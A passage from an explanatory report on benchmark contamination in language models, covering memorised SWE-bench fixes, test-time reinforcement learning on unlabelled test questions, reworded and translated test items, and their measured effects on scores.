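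*P*(*T*) = exp[ −*B*(*T* − 1) − *A*(*T*^(1−β) − 1)/(1 − β) ]

If *B* is clearly above zero, this chance falls exponentially with length. If *B* is close to zero, the result depends on β. With *A* = 0.1 and β = 0.5, for example, the chance of completing a solution is 17% at 100 tokens and 2% at 400. With β = 2, it stays at or above 90% at any length, because the model's certainty grows faster than the errors accumulate. By their estimate, a higher temperature lowers the effective value of β, which can move a model from behaving like the β = 2 example to behaving like the β = 0.5 one.

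They call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" for this reason. It worked well in their experiment because the models had almost no real mathematical ability to lose. A large model that can solve some problems and has memorised others might lose accuracy on both.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Nobody outside the company that trains a large commercial model knows how much of a test the model has seen. The best-known recent case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. In each task, the model receives a real bug report from an open-source Python project, along with the project's code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The original human fix, called the gold patch, is public, so a crawler can easily collect both the question and the answer.

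OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported serious problems with both the benchmark's tests and contamination. Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests rejected correct solutions because they checked for details that the task did not mention, such as a particular function name.

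A model that remembers the original fix can pass such tests anyway. GPT-5.2, a later model from OpenAI, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If recall explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's benchmark score. Some of this recall may not come from label-level exposure, since OpenAI traced the `edit_only` case to the project's release notes.

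OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 attempts at getting them to reveal what they remembered:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one bug from a short piece of its description.
- Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, from Google, reproduced details of a task description and its gold patch when given little more than the task's identification number.

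OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, and that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

The evidence of exposure is convincing, but it does not show how much the scores were inflated. OpenAI published selected examples without saying how many tasks each model had memorised, and it had no clean versions of the models for comparison. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI also had a possible commercial motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better than they are.

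Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* reports that models given only a bug report could name the file containing the bug in up to 76% of cases, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. General familiarity with popular projects could explain part of that difference. In a test described in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed every problem that any of the compared models seemed to have memorised. At the main threshold, the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation does not seem to explain most of that lead, although both models' scores could still be inflated.

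OpenAI briefly recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, after finding fewer signs of contamination in it and no model that could produce a complete gold patch. The company withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the withdrawal to July 2026 and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to publish scores on such benchmarks with footnotes about memorisation. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still publishes its method for running it.

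### Gains beyond the exposed items

Controlled experiments suggest that label-level exposure mostly helps a model on the exposed items, and sometimes only in their exact form. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems without changing their numbers, and separately changed the numbers without changing the wording. Models that had seen up to 316 copies of the originals solved at most 0.04% of either version, or two problems in 5,000. The uncontaminated models did no better, so the experiment could hardly have detected a small improvement in reasoning.

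The *Hubble* models are more informative here because they could already answer some questions in the benchmarks. After training on part of a benchmark, they generally did no better on its held-out items. But they made small gains on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on some versions of HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text.

WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. In an invented example, "Ann lent Beth money because ___ was rich", the answer is Ann, but if the sentence ends in "was broke", the answer is Beth. Models that had trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on unrelated unseen items, perhaps because they repeated the memorised name. Changing the format also hurt accuracy. When models had seen an item as a multiple-choice question and the test presented it as a sentence to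 complete, having more copies of the item in the training data could even lower their accuracy.

There is some evidence that training on test items also improves scores on other items. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" both for improvement on some items after training on exact duplicates of others and for the gains they found on held-out items after training on reworded material. The effect may depend on whether the model sees the items in pretraining or finetuning. Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of test examples in pretraining is too little to teach the task, whereas finetuning concentrates on the benchmark and could teach a capable model the benchmark's typical patterns.

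When contamination raises accuracy only on the leaked items, the total score rises by the share of leaked items multiplied by the average gain on them. In Bordt and colleagues' largest model, 12 copies raised accuracy on the leaked items by about 30 points. If a tenth of a benchmark leaked this way, its overall score would rise by about 3 points.

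## Data and information levels: questions without answers, and facts about the benchmark

When a question leaks without its label, training makes the question's words more probable but doesn't directly teach the answer. After training on the baker's problem without "36", a model predicts "12 rolls at 3 coins each" more easily, but no update has trained it to answer "36" rather than "15". Any gain in score has to be indirect. The model may have learned something about the vocabulary, the source or the usual phrasing, which could help it interpret the test question. Multiple-choice questions often leak with their options, but this makes the wrong options as familiar as the right one.

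### Test text with and without answers

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the answers add by pretraining small GPT-2 models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. One version was trained only on the ordinary corpus. A second was also trained on one copy of the test texts, and a third was also trained on the texts followed by the test prompt and the correct answer. The table gives average scores over three training runs per version.

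| Benchmark and measure | No test material | Test text only | Text with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment (accuracy) | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |
| MMLU, academic subjects (accuracy) | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |
| SQuAD, reading (word overlap with the correct answer) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, summarization (word overlap with the reference summary) | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |

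On the reading and summarization tests, seeing the text alone raised scores a little, and seeing the answers too raised them more. Text alone produced about 30% of the full gain on SQuAD and about half of it on CNN/Daily Mail. The summarization gain is uncertain because the uncontaminated models' scores varied by more than a point between runs. A separate automatic measure of summary coherence fell slightly after exposure to the articles alone.

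SST-2 seems to contradict the usual order, since the text alone helped more than the text with answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that classifying a short text depends mostly on understanding it, so the added prompts and labels may act as noise. The result may not need an explanation, though, because all three versions scored lower than a program that always answered "positive", which would have been right on about 56% of the sentences in their test. The MMLU scores are also below the 25% that guessing would give, so these models were too weak for either test to show much about the effect of exposure.

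When the test material was repeated up to 20 times, scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD first rose, then began to fall at around 10 copies, and in some cases ended below those of the uncontaminated models. This happened both with and without answers. Jiang and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for other datasets, and it did not appear in Bordt and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy kept rising up to 144 copies.

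The comparison also does not show whether the text helped because it came from the test or because it was more text of the right kind. To find out, Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, pretrained some models on unlabelled test text and others on unlabelled text drawn independently. Across 25 classification tasks and three models, including the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B, the study found no evidence that using the test text itself inflated the scores. At least in classification, then, unlabelled text seems to help by making a model familiar with a kind of text, and the model could also have gained that familiarity legitimately.

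### Source and target sentences in translation

A larger experiment, on machine translation, reached a similar result. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They searched the training data for the test sentences, found about 10% of them, and dropped those from the tests. They then started branches at different points in a clean training run and mixed in sentences from the 2023 tests of WMT, an annual translation competition, for ten language pairs. Each branch received source sentences, target sentences or complete pairs in the format of the test, with each sentence appearing 1, 10 or 100 times.

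The measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Complete source-target pairs raised the score by up to about 9 points in the smaller model and up to 30 in the larger one. Source or target sentences alone raised it for only some languages, and extra copies made little difference.

Part of any gain could be a real improvement in translation, since test translations are also good training material. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with the 2024 WMT tests, which none of the models had seen. After exposure to only one side of the translation pairs, scores changed by nearly the same amount on the exposed tests and the new ones, so the small gains were probably not specific to the leaked sentences. After exposure to complete pairs, the gain on the exposed tests was up to 26 points larger than on the new ones.

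The researchers also inserted both sides of each pair as separate texts, without marking them as translations of each other. A single copy inserted late in training inflated the scores more than target sentences alone, but less than complete pairs. The effect was larger when the model processed both sides in the same training step. A model can therefore partly connect a question and an answer that leaked separately, as can happen when a benchmark stores them in different files. This probably requires long, distinctive answers; a separate list of arithmetic labels containing "36" would not help a model solve the baker's problem.

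The effect of complete pairs also depended on when the model saw them and on its existing ability in the language. In one case, 100 copies early in training immediately raised the larger model's score by about 70 points, but only about 40 points of that gain remained after 100,000 more training steps. Exposure spread evenly over training left the largest inflation at the end, whereas in *Hubble* late exposure left more memorisation than even exposure. For Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, even 100 copies of complete pairs left the final scores below 2 points. All of these results come from a single ordering of the data and a single initialization for each model size, so small differences between languages mean little.

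### Reinforcement learning on unlabelled test questions

All these experiments trained models to predict the leaked text. A model can learn much more from an unlabelled question through reinforcement learning, because it has to answer the question. Training normally compares its answer with a stored correct one. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the stored answer with a majority vote, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning.

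For each test question, the model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as the label. It gives a reward of 1 to solutions that reach this answer and 0 to the others, then updates the model on 32 of the solutions to make the rewarded ones more likely. The program repeats this for all the questions several times, so the answer counts change as the model improves.

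The table shows scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, before and after this training. The models were trained on each test separately and then scored on that test.

| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% | 83.4% | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8% | 83.2% | 7.9% | 24.0% |
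| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 63.7% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 40.8% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 0% |

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers as rewards, and the model improved only slightly more than it had with the majority votes. The gains were less reliable on other tests. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

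Training can help even when many of the votes are wrong. Suppose a model answers the baker's problem eight times with 15, 15, 24, 30, 33, 40, 42 and 48. The majority label is 15, which is wrong, but six of the eight answers still correctly get a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, the majority label was correct for only 37% of the questions at the start of training, while 92% of the rewards were correct. The 92% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because training can still push the model towards a mistake when most rewards are correct. This happens in the example, where 15 is the only rewarded answer. Most of the benefit probably comes from the questions on which the majority is right.

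*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out when a majority vote is reliable for a question with two possible answers. If the model is right more than half the time, the majority of a large sample tends to be right, and otherwise it tends to be wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time will produce a correct majority in about 95% of samples of 65 answers, compared with about 5% for a model that is right 40% of the time. With more possible answers, the correct one can be the most common without reaching half the sample, but *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex reasoning tasks it is not always the most common. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the rewards can then reinforce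 the wrong answer.

The method can also make a model collapse into giving the same answer to almost every case. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applied it to a general model with 1.5 billion parameters on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of clinical cases. The model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, so they nearly always agreed, but only 25% were correct. Reinforcement learning on one labelled case beforehand prevented the collapse.

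### What the gains from unlabelled questions mean

These results suggest that unlabelled exposure is not always mild. Under the right conditions, test questions without answers raised a score by 37 points, nearly as much as the same questions with answers. A leaked question without an answer used to be of little use in reinforcement learning, because the program had nothing to compare the model's answer with. Now the program can compare it with a majority vote, so the question can serve as training material.

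However, most of the gain does not seem to depend on the particular questions. Wang and Heckel randomly split MATH-500 into two halves of 250 problems. They first trained several small models briefly with a single labelled example, then trained them with majority votes on one half and tested them on both. The models scored almost the same on the two halves. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, training on one benchmark also raised scores on others.

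Part of the gain probably comes from learning how to take the test. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, with a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote 2,339 on average before training. After training it wrote 624, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 71%. It may have failed many of these problems at first because it rambled or did not state its answer clearly. On the hardest problems, where it would also have needed more mathematical ability, accuracy rose by only 17 points.

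A score obtained this way may be a fair estimate of how the trained model would do on new problems of the same kind, but it is misleading when compared with the score of a model that did not get the same training. By contrast, a memorised label raises the score on one item without indicating how the model would do on other items.

The Qwen models' large gains may also come partly from answers that leaked in pretraining and that the majority vote then recovered. That part of the gain would belong to the label level. Zuo and colleagues describe the test questions as unseen but did not check this, and Qwen's developers have not released the pretraining data. The test on held-out problems cannot rule out a leak, because both halves of MATH-500 could have leaked equally. The smaller gain of Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation, but it also fits a difference in mathematical training.

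### What facts about a benchmark can reveal

At the information level, the training data includes facts about the benchmark but not the test questions. Each kind of fact that Xu and colleagues list could help a model in a different way. If the training data states that every question in a benchmark dates from 2021, the model can identify the prime minister a question refers to. Annotation guidelines, which Sainz and colleagues treat as a separate category, can settle borderline cases, for instance by classing a film review with equal praise and criticism as neutral. A published review of the benchmark might report that many labels in one subject are wrong and describe the typical mistake, which a model could reproduce to be marked correct. If the review quotes the faulty items, the contamination is also at the data or label level.

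The label distribution is the easiest of these to analyse mathematically. Suppose that 70% of the texts in a sentiment benchmark are neutral, 15% are positive and 15% are negative. For one particular text, the wording has a relative likelihood of 0.3 if the text is neutral, 0.5 if it is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the prior, which is the probability of each label before reading the text:

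P(label | text) = P(text | label) · P(label) / P(text)

The denominator is the same for all the labels and only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Label | Likelihood of the text | Result with equal priors | Known prior | Likelihood × known prior | Result with known prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.3 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.210 | 66.7% |
| Positive | 0.5 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.075 | 23.8% |
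| Negative | 0.2 | 20% | 0.15 | 0.030 | 9.5% |

The best answer is "positive" with equal priors but "neutral" with the benchmark's actual distribution, although the model understands the text no better. The model should now choose "positive" over "neutral" only if the wording is at least 4.7 times as likely in a positive text as in a neutral one (0.70 divided by 0.15).

On texts like this one, knowing the benchmark's label distribution raises expected accuracy from 24% to 67%. In a new collection with equally common labels, relying on that distribution would lower expected accuracy from 50% to 30%, so the benchmark score would overstate how well the model does elsewhere. However, if 70% of the texts the model meets in practice are also neutral, the new prior is correct and the higher score fairly reflects the model's performance.

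This calculation shows what an ideal reasoner could gain, but a language model trained on a sentence such as "70% of the labels are neutral" might gain nothing. To benefit, the model would have to remember the figure, recognise during the test that the question comes from this benchmark, and shift its answers accordingly. It could fail at any of these steps.

There is little direct evidence about the information level. The survey defines the level but does not measure its effect, and the argument about guidelines is based on their contents, not on a measured gain. In *DCR*, Xu and colleagues injected research papers about a fake news benchmark into training data, but such papers can contain example items and general knowledge of the task as well as facts about the benchmark. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on short texts that contain no benchmark items and state different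 label distributions for the same benchmark, some of them false. If each copy's answers shifted towards the distribution in its training text, the texts would clearly be the cause.

### Training for the test task

There is much better evidence about a related form of exposure, in which a model is trained on the kind of task that a benchmark sets. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training, such as adding question-and-answer templates to pretraining data. They do not regard this as misconduct, and they distinguish it from contamination because the training data need not include any benchmark data.

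They compared 56 base models, which had not yet gone through finetuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To separate the effect of newer training practices from that of more computation, they fitted this equation to the accuracy *A* of each model:

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

*C* is the computation spent on pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise above random guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

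Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then finetuned every model on the same task material before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant, mainly because the older models improved so much. When they finetuned copies of older models on this material, the copies outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had. Finetuning both the copies and the originals on the task then removed the gap.

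The benefit could still come from leaked test questions, so the researchers also changed the format of the tests. ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer text it finds most probable, without listing the options in the question. Scored this way, newer models had no clear advantage over older ones at equal computation. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, a large advantage appeared. When they converted MMLU to the format without listed options, its advantage disappeared. Memorised test content is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the questions and answers stayed the same. Newer models seem to have improved more at taking multiple-choice tests than in what they know.

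The case is weaker for GSM8K, which had no comparable test of format. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples can teach a model both mathematics and what a solution should look like, so the older models may have caught up partly by gaining an ability that the newer ones already had. The equal scores show that the newer models' advantage was easy to acquire, but they don't show that it was superficial.

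Training all the models on the same material also changed their rankings, by an average of 7.7 places per model on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. It also helped smaller models do better than chance. Among the older models, MMLU scores first rose above guessing at about 10²² operations of pretraining computation before finetuning, and at about 6 × 10²⁰ after finetuning on 64,000 examples. Many of the smaller models apparently had some of the relevant knowledge but could not use it in the test's format before finetuning.

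Wang and Heckel later extended the method and report that giving all models the same task training also makes their rankings more consistent across related benchmarks. To avoid finding suitable training data, they gave each model one labelled example and then used majority votes on the test questions. The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Several specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had published scores about 27 points above the base model on average, but this gap nearly vanished after this procedure. Models trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

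Their method deliberately exposes every model to the test questions, which the survey would class as data-level contamination. This makes the comparison fairer because all the models are exposed.

Developers have also gone further in fitting their training to tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. It trains a small classifier to recognise the 10% that match best, uses it to score the rest of the corpus, and keeps the top documents, up to a tenth of all tokens. Less directly, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma chose their mixtures of training data partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks. Knowledge of a benchmark can therefore influence a model through its developers' decisions, even if the training data never mention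 the benchmark.

### When knowledge of the format is fair preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model equal preparation for the test task instead of trying to forbid such preparation. They compare training for the task to athletes' preparation for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

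Wang and Heckel's method works well for comparing what models can achieve after adaptation, but it is less useful for judging a model that someone plans to use as it is. On MIMIC-CDM, training with the method raised the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%. The higher figure is a better indication of what the model has learned about medicine, but a hospital that used the model without further training would get accuracy closer to the lower figure.

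Whether knowledge of a format distorts a score therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If MMLU is meant to test knowledge of academic subjects, a model with more practice at choosing between lettered options has an unfair advantage. If the purpose is to find a model that will answer multiple-choice questions, skill at choosing between options is part of what the score should measure.

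One practical way to judge whether information about a benchmark is contamination is to ask whether its builders could give it to every model in the instructions without spoiling the result. They could say that the answer should be a single letter, or explain how the annotators defined "neutral", so it does little harm if a model learned these things in training. Telling the models that over 60% of the answers are C would spoil the result, because they could use that fact to score points without understanding the questions, and it is useless outside the test. By this standard, format knowledge and general guidelines are usually fair preparation, while accidental regularities in the labels are contamination. Guidelines that include worked examples from the test set are also contamination, because they reveal particular answers.

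## Semantic level: reworded items, shared sources and shared topics

The survey's semantic level ranges from reworded test questions to articles on the same subject, and a model can learn very different things from these texts. The table below orders them by how close they are to the baker's problem.

| Relation to the test item | Example of a training text | What a model could carry over to the test |
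|---|---|---|
| Reworded or translated item | "Twelve rolls went for 3 coins apiece, so the bakery took in 36 coins." | The answer |
| Different problem with the same solution | "A florist sells 7 bouquets at 5 coins each and earns 35 coins." | The method |
| Same source document | Other pages of the textbook that contains the baker's problem | Facts, typical phrasing, typical difficulty |
| Same topic | An article about the price of bread | Vocabulary and background knowledge |

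### Reworded and translated items

The experiment that Xu and colleagues cite in their survey comes from *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Yang's team had a strong language model reword the items of three benchmarks until a search for shared word sequences no longer matched them to the originals. They then finetuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and its programming version, CodeLlama, on the reworded items. The table gives the models' accuracy on the original questions, including those in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

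| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

For comparison, GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, and training on the original items gave 100% on all three benchmarks. The effect was weaker when the training text differed more from the original. When the larger CodeLlama was trained on the HumanEval solutions in C instead of reworded Python, its score rose only to 48.2%. Training on the solutions in five other programming languages at once raised it to 67.1%.

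The models went through the MMLU material 16 times, much more exposure than a stray paraphrase on a web page would give. The results show that training on a reworded item can give most of the benefit of training on the original. But because Yang and colleagues held out no items, we can't tell how much of that benefit came from recalling particular answers and how much came from practice with the benchmark.

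Translation has a similar effect. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two multilingual models on translated test items, each time using one benchmark in one of seven languages, and tested them on the English originals. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B rose from 42% to between 82% and 95% on MathQA, depending on the language, and from 64% to between 65% and 81% on MMLU. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, it rose 19 points after training on the Italian version but fell 15 after training on the Korean one. Yao and colleagues suspect that these erratic results came from poor translations, which they had made with Llama 3 8B itself.

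The gains on MathQA may be large because a translated arithmetic question keeps its numbers, and often its answer options, so more of the original survives than in a translated science question. Training on French, German, Italian or Spanish versions usually helped more than training on Chinese, Japanese or Korean ones. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the European languages share more word pieces with English.

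In a newer experiment with smaller doses of test material, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*) finetuned four models on English training material plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test items in Arabic. All four models' English MMLU accuracy rose with each increase in exposure. Between 0% and 100%, Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. On XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, two models improved, but Mistral's score fell sharply at full exposure.

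Part of the MMLU gain may have little to do with the leaked answers. Gemma 3 1B improved from 22.0% to 28.4%, but it started below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have learned only to handle the format. Each larger dose also added more training data, and no run added Arabic questions from outside the test for comparison.

### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In 2026, reworded test items accidentally entered a published model's training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes the training of Soofi S, an open model from a German consortium, on about 27 trillion tokens. For a late stage of pretraining, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues built QA-base, a dataset that contained reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. It made up about 0.05% of the data prepared for that stage.

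Soon after the release, outsiders noticed that the dataset also contained reworded questions from GPQA, in English and in machine-translated German. Some came from GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the benchmark's best questions. Droste and colleagues confirmed the finding and traced it to the script that assembled QA-base, which selected data labeled "train". GPQA has no training set, but its only set of questions carries that label by default on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. EvalScope's *gpqa diamond*, a documentation page for a testing tool, also lists "train" as the set on which to evaluate models.

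During the affected stage, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 correct answers to 86. The rise was gradual, and over the same period the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and engineering part of MMLU, so Droste and colleagues saw nothing unusual in the scores they monitored. The 11-point rise is a poor estimate of how much the leak inflated the score, because the model was improving in general and nobody trained a version without the leaked questions.

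In a July 2026 revision, the team removed the GPQA Diamond scores, recalculated every compared model's average without them, and released a corrected dataset. The same mistake had let three other benchmarks into the training data, including TruthfulQA, but the report included no scores for those. The team now checks each dataset against a list of approved training sets and searches the final mixture for word sequences shared with its tests, though such searches miss most reworded items. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) reports that the best models already score about 95% on this test, so the leak mattered mainly for comparisons among smaller open models.

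### Different problems with the same solution

Spiesberger and colleagues count many pairs of different problems as semantic duplicates when the same method solves both. One task in MBPP, for example, asks for the largest surplus of zeros over ones in any stretch of a binary string. In 11000, the last three digits give a surplus of 3. Olmo 3's later training data contain a task that asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If every 0 counts as +1 and every 1 as −1, the two tasks become the same, and one well-known algorithm solves both.

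To find out how common such pairs are, they searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all the data from its later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. The search had three steps:

- An embedding model turned every training text and test item into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings received similar numbers.
- For each test item and each of five training datasets, the researchers took 100 texts from the most similar 0.1%.
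- A language model judged whether each text was a duplicate of the item, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs that it had accepted.

Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the items from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. Easier problems had duplicates more often. Checking only the most similar text for each item would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of the CodeForces items. The search found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries. For ZebraLogic, it found a few semantic duplicates besides the many exact copies.

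Spiesberger and colleagues regard these percentages as lower bounds. They searched only a small part of the pretraining data, and in a comparison with human labels the first judge missed about 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. However, false alarms can raise the percentages, because a test item counts as duplicated if any one of its many candidates passes. In the comparison with human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. If these errors were independent, 100 unrelated texts would produce at least one false alarm 99% of the time. The second check removes some false alarms, and a 4.5% error rate is too low to explain why about 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates counted as duplicates, so the finding that duplicates are common probably holds.

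The kinds of duplicates found matter more for interpreting the result. The researchers had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type.

| How the training text relates to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translated into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| More general problem that includes the test problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
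| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The largest group in both benchmarks is different problems that share an algorithm, which many people would call ordinary practice material. The headline figures therefore do not mean that reworded versions of 76% of CodeForces and all of MBPP leaked.

MBPP also consists of elementary tasks that programmers solve all the time. One of the matches is a one-line C function for the volume of a sphere, which gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. Any large collection of code will contain thousands of functions like this, and a developer could hardly remove them all without damaging the model's ability to program. For MBPP, the 100% figure probably reflects how ordinary the tasks are as much as it reflects contamination.

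### Finetuning on half of a benchmark

Finding a duplicate in the training data does not show that it raised a score, so Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark, a different test of a similar ability. If training improves that ability in general, the control score should rise too.

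The researchers made the duplicates differently for each benchmark. MuSR's program builds each murder mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects, such as motive and opportunity. They used it to write new stories from the same tree, or from a tree with some facts changed but the same murderer. For ZebraLogic, a language model reworded the clues or replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes, and a script shuffled the order of the clues. For MBPP, a language model reworded the tasks and wrote different Python solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked reasoning for the training items.

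| Training material | Seen items | Held-out items | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New story, same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| New story, many facts changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
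| Reworded | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Shuffled, replaced and reworded | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the models did equally well on seen and held-out mysteries, so seeing a particular mystery in training gave them no measurable advantage. They seem to have learned how to solve mysteries of this kind. The worked reasoning probably contributed. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on MuSR, and when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning, the finetuned models reached only 81% to 83%. Training on entirely new mysteries from the same program might have helped just as much. Testing this would separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of practising the format with good worked reasoning.

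On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates mostly failed to raise accuracy. Simple rewording left scores on both the seen and held-out halves within about two points of the starting score, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes moved the puzzles and their worked solutions too far from the test. Exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on seen items and 6.5 on held-out ones. But Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark during reinforcement learning, so many of the held-out puzzles were not new to it.

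On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy on the seen items by 16.6 points and barely changed the held-out score, as recall of particular answers would. Semantic duplicates helped less on seen items but raised the held-out score by 7.2 points. They also raised HumanEval by 11.7 points, more than they raised MBPP itself. This looks like a general improvement in programming, or at least in writing short Python functions. The training solutions had an explanatory comment above each line, which may have made them better teaching material than the originals. With only about 210 items in each half, the held-out gain is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it may be partly chance.

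### Semantic duplicates at an estimated natural rate

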